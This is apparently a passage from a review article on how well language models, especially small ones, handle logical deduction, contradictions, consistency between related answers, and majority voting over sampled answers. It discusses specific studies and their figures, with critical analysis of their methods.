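Many of these problems need only modus ponens, the rule of inference that if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true. For example, if every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Adding a statement about all carnivores allows another modus ponens step, so researchers can make the proof as long as they like.

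Given a set of premises, a statement is true if they imply it and false if they imply its opposite. If they imply neither, it is undetermined. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, give an example whose premises are that nails are made of iron, anything made of iron is metal, and metals conduct electricity. Given these premises, the statement "nails cannot conduct electricity" is false. Without the premise that nails are made of iron, the statement would be undetermined, even though most people know it's false.

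Early models did very badly on questions with these three answers. Cheng and colleagues cite a score of 33.63% on the FOLIO question set for LLaMA 13B, which is slightly larger than a small model. Guessing would score 33.33%.

More recent models still confuse false statements with undetermined ones. *QMFOL* (2026) tested larger models on generated problems. Most got over 98% of the true statements right, though Qwen3 32B often called them undetermined. Even GPT-5.4 (size undisclosed) with high reasoning effort called 5.7% of the false statements undetermined. A model can confirm a true statement by reasoning forward from the premises, but to reject a false one it has to derive the opposite and notice the conflict. If it finds no conflict, it tends to answer "unknown".

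### Why the words are invented

A model could answer the question about nails from memory. To prevent this, Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated problems about invented categories such as wumpuses and tumpuses. They also made two versions with real categories, one with true facts and the other with mostly false facts, such as "all mammals are cats".

The main model was a version of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model whose size OpenAI did not disclose. It did much better with true facts than with invented words, and its accuracy didn't drop when the proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He think it used facts learned in training to skip steps. It did slightly worse with false facts than with invented words.

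Invented words don't remove every shortcut. When a problem asked whether Sally was a vertebrate, only one sentence in the premises mentioned vertebrates, and the answer depended on whether that sentence contained "not". InstructGPT could predict the answers to such problems almost perfectly. Saparov and He therefore added a sentence about an unconnected category, such as "every insect is not a vertebrate", so that a model could no longer find the answer just by checking for "not".

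### Valid steps in the wrong direction

The sentences followed a simple grammar, so a program could translate the model's written steps back into logic. The program checked whether each step followed from the premises and earlier steps, whether it skipped anything, and whether it belonged to the correct proof. For example, if Fae is a carnivore, all carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous, then "Fae is a mammal" is a valid step but doesn't help prove that Fae is not herbivorous. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

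On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were valid by the strictest standard and 5.9% were invalid. Yet when the premises were in the reverse order of the proof, only about 55% of its proofs succeeded. In failed proofs, the first step off the correct path was usually valid but misleading.

In one of these problems, the model had to determine whether Alex, a zumpus, was hot. It correctly derived that Alex was a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. The premises said that dumpuses are not hot, which would have finished the proof, but they also said that dumpuses are vumpuses. The model applied the second rule and then concluded that Alex was a numpus. No rule in the premises applied to numpuses, so the model added one that was not there, "numpuses are jompuses", which led back to zumpuses. It finally concluded that Alex was feisty and answered "True".

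The model sometimes returned to the correct path after a misleading step, but this became less likely the further it strayed. Saparov and He tried to teach it to backtrack by giving it worked examples that explored wrong paths first. The examples made no real difference, as the share of correct proofs only went from 54.5% to 55%.

They also tested GPT-3 models that they list at 350M, 1.3B and 6.7B. These did no better than chance, and their first errors were more often invalid or skipped steps. So the finding that models reason validly but plan badly was about one large model from 2022. The small models of the time could not reliably make the individual steps.

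### Small models checked step by step

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, checked the steps of two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also fine-tuned both on proofs written in ordinary language. Their hardest question set, FLD, has problems of up to 19 steps with the answers true, false and unknown. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini (size undisclosed), decided whether each step was valid, and the researchers counted a step as relevant if a later step used its conclusion. All figures are percentages:

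| Model | Right answers on FLD | Solutions with only valid steps | Solutions with only relevant steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given examples | 41.0 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67.5 | 40.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, given examples | 53.2 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 71.0 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed), given examples | 58.3 | 7.6 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), given examples | 77.3 | 13.1 | 33.8 |

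Even DeepSeek-R1 rarely wrote a solution without an invalid step, although it usually got the answer right. This standard is harsh for long proofs, because one invalid step fails the whole solution. The judge's mistakes may also lower the figures. The judge agreed with human labels on over 98% of 200 steps, but if it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, it would fail about a quarter of flawless 15-step solutions. That error rate is still far too small to explain a figure as low as 4.5%.

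Fine-tuning on proofs made models much more likely to write solutions with only valid steps, but less likely to write solutions with no unused steps. Learning to make valid steps evidently doesn't teach a model to choose useful ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models trained on ordinary language write exploratory steps because they are uncertain which inference will help.

A small model can learn both with the right training. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on records of A* search written out as text, then trained them with reinforcement learning. A* search keeps a list of statements it could take up next and chooses the one with the lowest sum of the cost of deriving it and the estimated cost of reaching the goal from there. A program parsed the proofs and gave no credit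 if any necessary step was wrong.

Before training, both models scored about 0% even with examples in the prompt, and they often invented rules. After training, the 3B model scored up to 93.5% on ProofWriter, a set of short deduction problems, compared with 79.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 670B), which was only given examples in the prompt. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on thousands of problems of the same kind. Still, a 3B model can clearly learn to plan proofs.

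The training was less successful on DeepRD, a set with longer proofs and more wrong turns. There the researchers fine-tuned models on records of searches with different amounts of guidance. Models trained on a search with perfect estimates of the remaining distance to the goal solved fewer problems than models trained on a search with no estimates. A perfectly guided search makes few wrong turns, and a model that copies it has to guess which turn is right without the estimates that guided the search.

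### Long series, irrelevant rules and contradictions

Opedal and colleagues required a full proof, but most tests still score only the final answer. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, did so for 16 open-weight models of up to 27B. They wanted to know which of three difficulties causes the most trouble, and tested each in its own phase, using random names with no meaning:

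- In the first phase, the model had to follow a series of 1 to 128 rules ("if A then B", "if B then C" and so on) from a given fact to the statement in the question.
- In the second, the series always had four rules, but the researchers mixed in 1 to 128 irrelevant ones.
- In the third, the series had five rules, and an extra premise contradicted something that followed from them. This premise came either before or after the rules.

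The model had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". There were 20 trials for each setting, or 40 in the third phase, half with the contradiction first and half with it last. The researchers raised the number of rules step by step and, for small models, stopped when accuracy fell below 95%. No small model reached 95% on contradictions, so the researchers tested them only on the easiest version, which had one irrelevant rule.

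These are the results for the ten small models. The third column gives accuracy on a series of 128 rules, and the fourth gives the number of irrelevant rules at which accuracy first fell below 95%:

| Model | Type | 128 rules | Irrelevant rules | Contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | never | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 32 | 0% |
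| Granite 3.3 8B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 128 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | never | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 128 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, compressed | Reasoning | 100% | never | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Reasoning | 100% | never | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 95% | 128 | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B (about 2B effective) | Reasoning | 95% | 128 | 67.5% |
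| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 70% | 128 | 72.5% |

Islam and colleagues also list Phi-4-reasoning-plus among the small reasoning models, but it has 14B parameters, and they tested it again in their large group. It got 5 of 7 contradictions right (71%) in one run and 19 of 40 in the other. The 71% means very little because the other 33 trials in that run ran out of memory on an 8 GB graphics card.

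Larger instruction-tuned models did no better on contradictions. Mistral Small 24B got 1 of 320 right and Gemma 3 27B got none. The researchers conclude that long series and irrelevant rules cause little trouble, and that models are weakest on contradictions. They think instruction-tuned models follow the series of rules and ignore the premise that conflicts with it.

The irrelevant rules were easy to ignore, though, because they were about names that did not appear in the main series, and nothing in the premises made them apply (apart from two accidental overlaps in the tests of the large models). A model working forward from the given fact therefore never had to choose between two rules. The zumpus problem did require such a choice, because one rule about dumpuses finished the proof and another led away from it. High scores with 128 irrelevant rules thus don't show that small models have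 overcome the difficulty that Saparov and He found.

### One contradictory problem

Here is a problem of the third kind, with letters instead of random names:

- If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F.
- If Y then Z.
- A is true.
- C is false.

The question is whether F is true. Modus ponens leads from A to B and from B to C, but the last premise is that C is false, so the premises contradict each other. A model that fails to detect the contradiction, or detects it and continues anyway, will derive D, E and F from C and answer "True". Islam and colleagues count only "Indeterminate" as correct.

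Classical logic does not favor that answer. Since C is true, "either C is true or F is false" is also true. But C is also false, so F must be false. The same premises therefore prove both that F is true and that it is false. Contradictory premises prove every statement, whereas an undetermined statement is one that the premises neither prove nor disprove. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that "Indeterminate" is their own convention. They prompted the models to rely only on the rules and to finish with one of the three words, but did not tell them what to do if the premises conflicted.

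A model could also answer "Indeterminate" without recognising the contradiction. If it lets "C is false" replace its earlier conclusion about C, it can no longer derive D, and F is undetermined. This reading is more natural when that premise comes last. Four of the five small reasoning models scored higher with that order, with 62 of 80 right against 36 of 80 when the contradiction came first. But DeepSeek-R1 14B (a distilled model) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus did better in the large group when the contradiction came first.

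### A model that always answers "True"

"True" is the right answer to every problem in the first two phases and to none in the third. A program that always printed "True" would therefore score 100%, 100% and 0%, almost exactly what the instruction-tuned models scored. Islam and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that differences between the phases may come from a preference for certain answers.

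A strong preference for "True" would be enough to produce nearly all of the instruction-tuned models' results, although some of these models did not answer "True" every time. Llama 3.1 8B got 2 of 20 problems wrong with 32 irrelevant rules, and Phi-4-mini got 4 of 20 wrong with 128.

These models probably wrote few steps, if any. The prompt didn't ask for them, and the software cut replies off at 128 tokens, compared with 6,144 or 8,192 for the small reasoning models. A proof with 128 steps cannot fit into 128 tokens. The researchers excluded replies that hit the limit, and instruction-tuned models produced hardly any, so the models must have answered the longest problems without writing out the proof. Their perfect scores on those problems are therefore not evidence about chains of thought.

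The 128-rule problems are also weak evidence about deduction. Every statement that appears anywhere in their premises is true, so a model can answer correctly without following the rules. Saparov and He had removed a very similar shortcut in 2022. On the five-step problems in their question set, where the answer can be true or false and guessing would score 50%, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% when asked directly and 63.8% with a chain of thought. Those problems are harder because they contain branches and the word "not", but it's still difficult to believe that the same model can reliably follow 128 rules.

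Some small models can handle the five-step problems. Qwen2.5 7B scored 90.6% on them when asked directly, and Llama reached 99.6% after fine-tuning on three-step problems.

### What the contradiction scores can support

The 0% score shows that these instruction-tuned models, given this prompt and little room to reason, don't point out that the premises conflict without being asked. With 40 trials each, the true rate for any one small model could be as high as about 9%. The score doesn't show whether the models could detect the conflict if asked to look for it.

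A higher token limit may not be enough by itself to produce correct answers. The compressed Gemma 4 12B could write up to 6,144 tokens but got only 3 of 40 right. However, if it answered without reasoning first, as Gemma 4 models can, the higher limit would have made no difference.

The evidence from the other four small reasoning models is stronger. On the most similar problems without a contradiction, which had four rules and one irrelevant rule, each model answered "True" at least 95% of the time. On contradictory problems, they answered "Indeterminate" between 42.5% and 72.5% of the time. A fixed preference for one answer cannot explain this change, so the models must have been reacting to something in the contradictory premises. That could have been either the contradiction or simply a statement that something is false, since such statements appeared only in the third phase.

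An experiment in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) removes one of these doubts. It gave models contradictory descriptions of where objects lie on an imaginary map and told them either to infer how two objects were related or to point out the inconsistency. Across 380 problems, Llama 3 8B reported the inconsistency 9.5% of the time and Qwen2 7B 21.8%. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, presumably the 8B Llama and the 7B Qwen, did so 31.1% and 41.3% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini (size undisclosed) did so 99% of the time.

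So small instruction-tuned models often miss contradictions even when the prompt mentions the possibility, and small reasoning models do somewhat better. However, all 380 problems were contradictory, so a model that always reported a contradiction would have scored 100%. The results don't show how often the models would report a contradiction where there was none, the reverse of the problem with the answer "True".

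The claim that contradictions are harder for small models than long series or irrelevant rules remains unproven. To test it properly, researchers could write four versions of each problem, in which the premises make the statement true, make it false, leave it undetermined or contradict each other about it. Every version should contain a negative premise, so that the presence of one doesn't reveal the answer. The prompt should define all four answers, including one for contradictory premises. A model that always answered "True" would then score 25%.

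Each model should also answer once directly and once with enough tokens to write out its steps, which a program could check. If an instruction-tuned model got the first three versions right but still answered "True" to the contradictory one, Islam and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing. If it got the contradictory version right only when it wrote out its steps, their result would mainly reflect the 128-token limit and a prompt that didn't ask for steps.

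## Tests of agreement between logically related answers

Most questions that people ask a language model don't come with an answer to check against, as generated deduction problems do. Researchers can still catch errors by checking whether the model's answers to related questions conflict, as with the model that says 7 pens are left but denies that fewer than 8 are left. If a model contradicts itself on 40% of such pairs, at least 20% of its individual answers are wrong, although the test doesn't show which ones.

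### Four relations and their probability rules

Some of these tests compare yes-or-no answers, and others compare probabilities. If P(p) is the probability that a model gives to a statement p, logic limits which probabilities fit together:

| Relation | Meaning | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | "Not p" is true exactly when p is false | P(p) + P(not p) = 1 |
| Entailment | Whenever p is true, q is true | P(p) ≤ P(q) |
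| Equivalence | p and q entail each other | P(p) = P(q) |
| Transitivity | If p entails q and q entails r, then p entails r | P(p) ≤ P(q) ≤ P(r) |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "a golden retriever is a dog", 0.6 to "a golden retriever is a mammal", and 1 to "all dogs are mammals". Since all dogs are mammals, the probability for "mammal" should be at least 0.8. The first two probabilities instead imply a chance of at least 0.2 that a golden retriever is a dog but not a mammal, which contradicts the third. Yes-or-no questions about golden retrievers would miss this inconsistency, because the model would presumably answer yes to both.

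The violation can occur even if the model is less than certain that all dogs are mammals. If the model gives that statement a probability of 0.9, the probability for "mammal" must be at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The figures are compatible only if the model gives the statement a probability of 0.8 or less.

Consistent probabilities, like consistent ordinary answers, can be wrong. A model that gives 0.9 to both "a golden retriever is a reptile" and "a golden retriever is cold-blooded" satisfies the entailment rule. A model that gives 0.5 to every statement satisfies all four rules, but its probabilities don't help the user distinguish true statements from false ones.

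### Predicting and reusing one's own answers

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) describe two early tests in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. (This is a different group from the one that planted hints in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.) The first test measures hypothetical consistency, a model's ability to predict what it would answer in another context. Suppose a model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film of 2022. If it names *Turning Red* when asked how it would answer that question, it is hypothetically inconsistent.

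In the experiment, each model had to pick out its own continuation of a text from five options. The other four were the real continuation and continuations by three other models. OpenAI's ada, babbage and curie did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The larger davinci-003 scored 26–31% on Wikipedia articles and 30–37% on everyday conversations, and GPT-4 reached 59.9% on the conversations. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of any of these models, but ada, babbage and curie probably have 350M, 1.3B and 6.7B parameters.

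This tests self-prediction more than logic, since a model can mispredict what it would write without contradicting itself about the world. The small models may also have had trouble with the five-option format. Chen and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, partly because they marked a model wrong if it wrote an equivalent phrase instead of the option's letter.

A model shows compositional consistency if its final answer stays the same when its own answer to part of a problem replaces that part. For example, a researcher can ask for (3 × 4) − 5 and, separately, for 3 × 4. If the model answers 12 to the multiplication, the researcher then asks for 12 − 5. The answer should match the model's answer to (3 × 4) − 5.

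Chen and colleagues tested this on 400 arithmetic expressions, with numbers up to 999 and brackets nested up to five deep. They also tested it on translating geography questions into a database language. Even the best models, davinci-003 and GPT-4, were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on translation.

These rates partly measure accuracy, because the researchers counted a case as consistent only if the answer to the smaller problem was correct. If a model says that 3 × 4 is 15 and answers 10 to both 3 × 4 − 5 and 15 − 5, its answers agree with each other, but the researchers classify them as inconsistent. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model got the smaller problem right and then gave two different final answers. The models answered without writing steps, so replacing 3 × 4 with 12 also made the problem easier. Many of these conflicts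 may only show that a model could do one operation at a time but not several at once, which is the usual reason for letting it write a chain of thought.

### Five versions of one question

A more recent test rewords a question so that the correct answer either stays the same or reverses. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the first question gives the premises "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "it is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the first premise with its logically equivalent contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The other three ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet (a double negation), whether the ground is not wet (which reverses the answer), and whether the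 ground is "made wet".

A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly, so this test does use an answer key. These are the percentages for two OpenAI models whose sizes are not public:

| Model | Original question correct | All five correct | With a chain-of-thought prompt | With high reasoning effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 85.4 |
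| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

The fall from 98.9% to 60.3% occurs partly because getting five questions right is harder than getting one right. A model that answered each question correctly 90.4% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in about 60% of families.

Contrapositives, though, account for about 80 of GPT-5.4-mini's 139 inconsistent families. The model got both the original and the passive version right in 98.7% of families with a passive version, but both the original and the contrapositive right in only 72.4%. Gu and Chen conclude that, at least for this model, the difficulty lies in the logic and not in the change of wording.

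Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference. High reasoning effort, a setting that makes the models reason before they answer, helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but left GPT-5.4's total unchanged. For GPT-5.4, it raised the share of consistent families from 50% to 94% on nested negations but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". At this setting, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 on the "all" and "some" questions, all of which were wrong according to the answer key.

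Gu and Chen describe this as excessive caution. It may also reflect a difference in convention. In ordinary speech, "all the boxes contain pens" suggests that there are some boxes, but in modern logic it is true even if there are none, so "some box contains pens" does not follow. A model that applied the logical convention would lose marks without contradicting itself. The published error counts don't show whether this happened.

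### Probabilities in small base models

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested the probability rules directly on small base models, which have had only the first round of training. For example, they gave a model the words "A golden retriever is a" and recorded the probability that the next token would be "dog".

Such a probability can't be read directly as the probability that the statement is true, because the probabilities of all the possible next words must add up to 1. SmolLM2-135M gave "airplane" only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", although the completed sentence is true. The researchers therefore calibrated the figures by multiplying the odds of each word by roughly the number of words that the model was choosing among, here about 53. They report that this raised "airplane" to 0.58, but their formula gives about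 0.23. Both figures are far above the 0.001 they report for "airplane" after "A computer is an".

To test entailment, they treated the two predictions as independent and calculated 1 − P(p) × (1 − P(q)), the probability of avoiding the combination that entailment rules out, where p is true and q is false. A pair passes if the result is above 0.75, the value for two probabilities of 0.5. The golden retriever pair, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, fails because 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. Every pair that fails also breaks the rule P(p) ≤ P(q), except when both probabilities are exactly 0.5. Some pairs that break the rule still pass, such as 0.3 and 0.2.

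The negation test compares a word's probability after a statement and after its negated form. By the researchers' formula, a pair passes only if exactly one of the two calibrated probabilities is above 0.5. In the location test, a model likewise has to favour exactly one of two countries, for example France and not Germany for Paris. These are the percentages of examples that passed:

| Base model | Entailment | Transitivity | Negation | Location |
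| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 79.7 | 81.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.8 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.2 | 40.4 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7 | 52.7 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8 | 45.5 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 82.8 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.3 | 64.2 | 18.9 | 25.9 |
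| Qwen3 4B | 73.0 | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.6 | 53.7 | 20.8 | 14.8 |

Within each family, larger models did worse on entailment and transitivity. A second set of entailment scores for the same models is a few points lower but shows the same trend. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. For example, after "Satsuma is a type of", Gemma 3 270M gave 0.03 to "mandarin" and 0.76 to "fruit", while the 12B model gave 0.62 to "mandarin" and 0.12 to "fruit". The 12B model fails the test because it rates the more specific word as more likely, as a well-informed human writer might. These figures are not evidence that it would label "a satsuma is a fruit" as false.

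The calibration method also affects the results. Gemma 3 12B passed 23.8% of the location examples with the main method, but 44.4% and 59.4% with two alternatives. The same model's negation scores stayed between 17% and 19% whatever the method, so calibration is less likely to explain those failures. The wording of the examples might still explain them. "A golden retriever is not a dog" is false, but the same words could begin "a golden retriever is not a dog for a small flat", so "dog" can be a reasonable next word after both "is a" and "is not a".

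These models were not asked whether the statements were true, and they wrote no reasoning steps. The scores are therefore good evidence of how small models assign probabilities to next words, but much weaker evidence that an instruction-tuned model of the same size would contradict itself in conversation.

### The same sentence as speaker and listener

"It is raining, but I don't believe it is" is an odd thing to say, even though both halves can be true at once. This is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half clashes with asserting the first.

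Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to compare how a model expects someone to speak with how it interprets what they say. Five of their 12 models were small: K2-Horizon 3.7B and 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, and Gemma 4 12B. The researchers tested each with reasoning off and on.

The test used 12 situations involving a speaker called Robin. In one, Robin has checked a gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. For each situation, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. In a separate prompt, it received one of the sentences and rated how likely each situation was. If a model's ratings rule out Robin saying "the gate is closed, but I don't believe that" in some situation, the model should not infer that situation when it receives the sentence. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding what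 Robin ought to say.

Qwen3.5 4B and K2-Horizon 7B gave consistent answers in every situation with reasoning off, but none of the small models did with reasoning on. Zheng and colleagues report most error rates by model family, combining small and larger models. When a model ruled out the sentence in a situation, it still inferred that situation from the sentence 2–34% of the time with reasoning off and 27–58% of the time with reasoning on.

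In the situation with the gate, Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning on gave 64% of its rating to "the gate is not closed" and only 8% to the Moorean sentence. When it received the Moorean sentence, it gave this situation 18%, more than any of the other 11. If all 12 situations were equally likely beforehand, its ratings for Robin's speech would imply about 10%. The model could be treating some situations as more common than others, which would explain a difference this small. But that would not explain a percentage above zero for a situation in which the model had ruled the sentence out completely, because the sentence could not have come from that situation, however common it is.

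The models evidently knew something about the paradox. In 70% of the reasoning traces for sentences without context, they rejected the sentence after naming Moore's paradox or stating the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Yet they did not apply the rule in the same way in both roles. High reasoning effort had improved GPT-5.4-mini's agreement across reformulated questions, so the effect of reasoning on consistency evidently depends on the model and on the kind of agreement measured.

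### Judging one's own answers

Another test asks a model to produce something with a certain property and then, in a new prompt, to judge whether the result has that property. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran 12 tests of this kind on ten large models, covering 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attacks. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" the right answer, and was inconsistent if it then chose another option.

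The scores are adjusted so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 (sizes undisclosed). Models' answers agreed much more often when they had to write a valid example of a concept and then judge it, and the average score was 0.89.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are safer for work in which they check their own output. They compared the consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a list that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy on medical exam questions (p = 0.036).

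The association holds only between models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it (p = 0.66). With only ten models, some other difference between them could easily explain the association. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to answer yes. A model that approves whatever it is shown would agree with itself on many of the tests without giving better answers, and it would be useless for checking its own work. None of the ten models is small, so the result may not carry over to models with 4B or 8B parameters.

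### When agreement or contradiction misleads

Stability is still some evidence that an answer is right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, sampled 30 answers to each question as written and 30 with an irrelevant sentence on a similar topic placed in front. For instance, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They then measured how much the answers shifted.

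On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models of various sizes. On high-school statistics questions from MMLU, the figure was only 60% (chance is 50%), and the models' wrong answers to many of these questions were highly stable. Within the Llama and Mistral families, stability generally predicted correctness better in larger models, so it is probably less useful for small ones.

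A model can also seem to contradict itself when it hasn't. Wu and colleagues point out that paraphrasing a question can change its meaning, especially when another language model does the paraphrasing. If someone rewrites "are fewer than 8 pens left?" as "are no more than 8 pens left?", a model that counts 8 pens should answer no to the original and yes to the paraphrase.

The answer format can have a similar effect. A model that isn't sure whether any pens are left may assign a probability of 0.5 to both p and "not p", which obeys the negation rule. If it has to answer yes or no, a slight preference for "yes" makes it affirm both. An option such as "cannot be determined" would let it express the doubt, but a model's use of that option may not match the answer key, as GPT-5.4's answers about "all" and "some" suggest.

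Random sampling produces contradictions too. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to p and 0.4 to "not p", and each yes-or-no answer is sampled separately with those probabilities. The answers will be yes to both statements in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of trials and no to both in another 24%, so they will contradict each other 48% of the time even though the probabilities obey the negation rule exactly. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most likely answer, as Gu and Chen did for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't offer the setting. Otherwise, they should also measure how often the model's answers differ when the same question is repeated, and count only contradictions beyond what that randomness would produce as failures of logic.

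## Repeated sampling and majority voting

Self-consistency voting samples a model's answer to the same question several times and returns the most common one, whereas tests of logical consistency compare a model's answers to different questions. Voting improves many models without retraining, and people often treat agreement among the samples as a sign that the answer is right.

### How the vote works

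The method comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. (This is not the group that trained toy transformers on noisy steps.) It has three steps:

1. Give the model a few worked examples that show their steps, followed by the question.
2. Sample several chains of thought, drawing each token at random from the likelier candidates instead of always taking the most likely one, so that the chains differ.
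3. Extract the final answer from each chain and return the answer that occurs most often.

The method returns the most common final answer among the sampled chains. For example, if five chains about the boxes of pens end in 7, 10, 7, 17 and 7, it returns 7. Although the method is usually called majority voting, an answer wins if it has more votes than any other, even if that is far fewer than half.

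Wang and colleagues assumed that correct chains, even when they take different routes, tend to agree on the final answer more than mistaken chains do. They sampled 40 chains per question and compared the majority answer with the answer from a single chain made of the most likely tokens. On GSM8K, voting raised the score of PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, LaMDA 137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2 20B, the smallest model they tested, from 4.1% to 7.3%. They concluded that larger models gain more, which is true in percentage points, though UL2's score grew the most in proportion.

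### When voting helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability p each time. The chance that at least three of five independent samples are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A majority vote over five samples raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to about 68%, but lowers it from 40% to about 32%. With 41 samples, the chances become about 90% and 10%. Unlike answers from five people with different backgrounds, samples from one model are independent draws from the same distribution, so drawing more of them only makes the model's most likely answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right.

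When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being right and no two wrong answers match. With five samples, the right answer wins outright if it appears at least twice, which happens 47% of the time. With 40 samples, it almost always wins. But if one wrong answer has a 45% chance of appearing in each sample, the right answer will almost always lose given enough samples. With five samples and ties broken at random, it still wins about 33% of the time, slightly more than the 30% for a single sample, because the scattered wrong answers rarely win the vote. With 40 samples, it wins only about 13% of the time.

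Majority voting can raise average accuracy even if it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On four of them, it is right 60% of the time. On the other six, it is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average. A vote over very many samples gets the first four questions right and the other six wrong, which raises the average to 40%.

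### Hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in two small instruction-tuned models. Each answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond at least 64 times, with a chain of thought each time:

| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote over 64 | Questions that voting made worse | Largest loss | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
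| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 47 points | 66 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% | 46 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and fixed the predictions before testing them on the other 151. Voting made results worse on 60.3% of those 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

These rates overstate the harm done by voting. A question counts as worse if voting lowers the chance of a right answer at all. This includes questions that the model got right once in 64 attempts, where voting lowered the chance by less than two percentage points. The rate also follows almost directly from the models' low accuracy, since any model whose most common answer is usually wrong will have a high rate. Llama's vote was right on 62 questions and wrong on 136. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 130 of those 136, and on the other six the chance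 was already zero because no sample was right.

Voting raised average accuracy, which is the relevant measure for someone who can't tell in advance on which questions voting will hurt. For Qwen, however, all of the improvement came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. On the other 151, its accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting, so the extra 63 samples didn't improve it. Llama's accuracy on those 151 questions rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its starting accuracy was no better than guessing.

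### Voting with models of 1B and below

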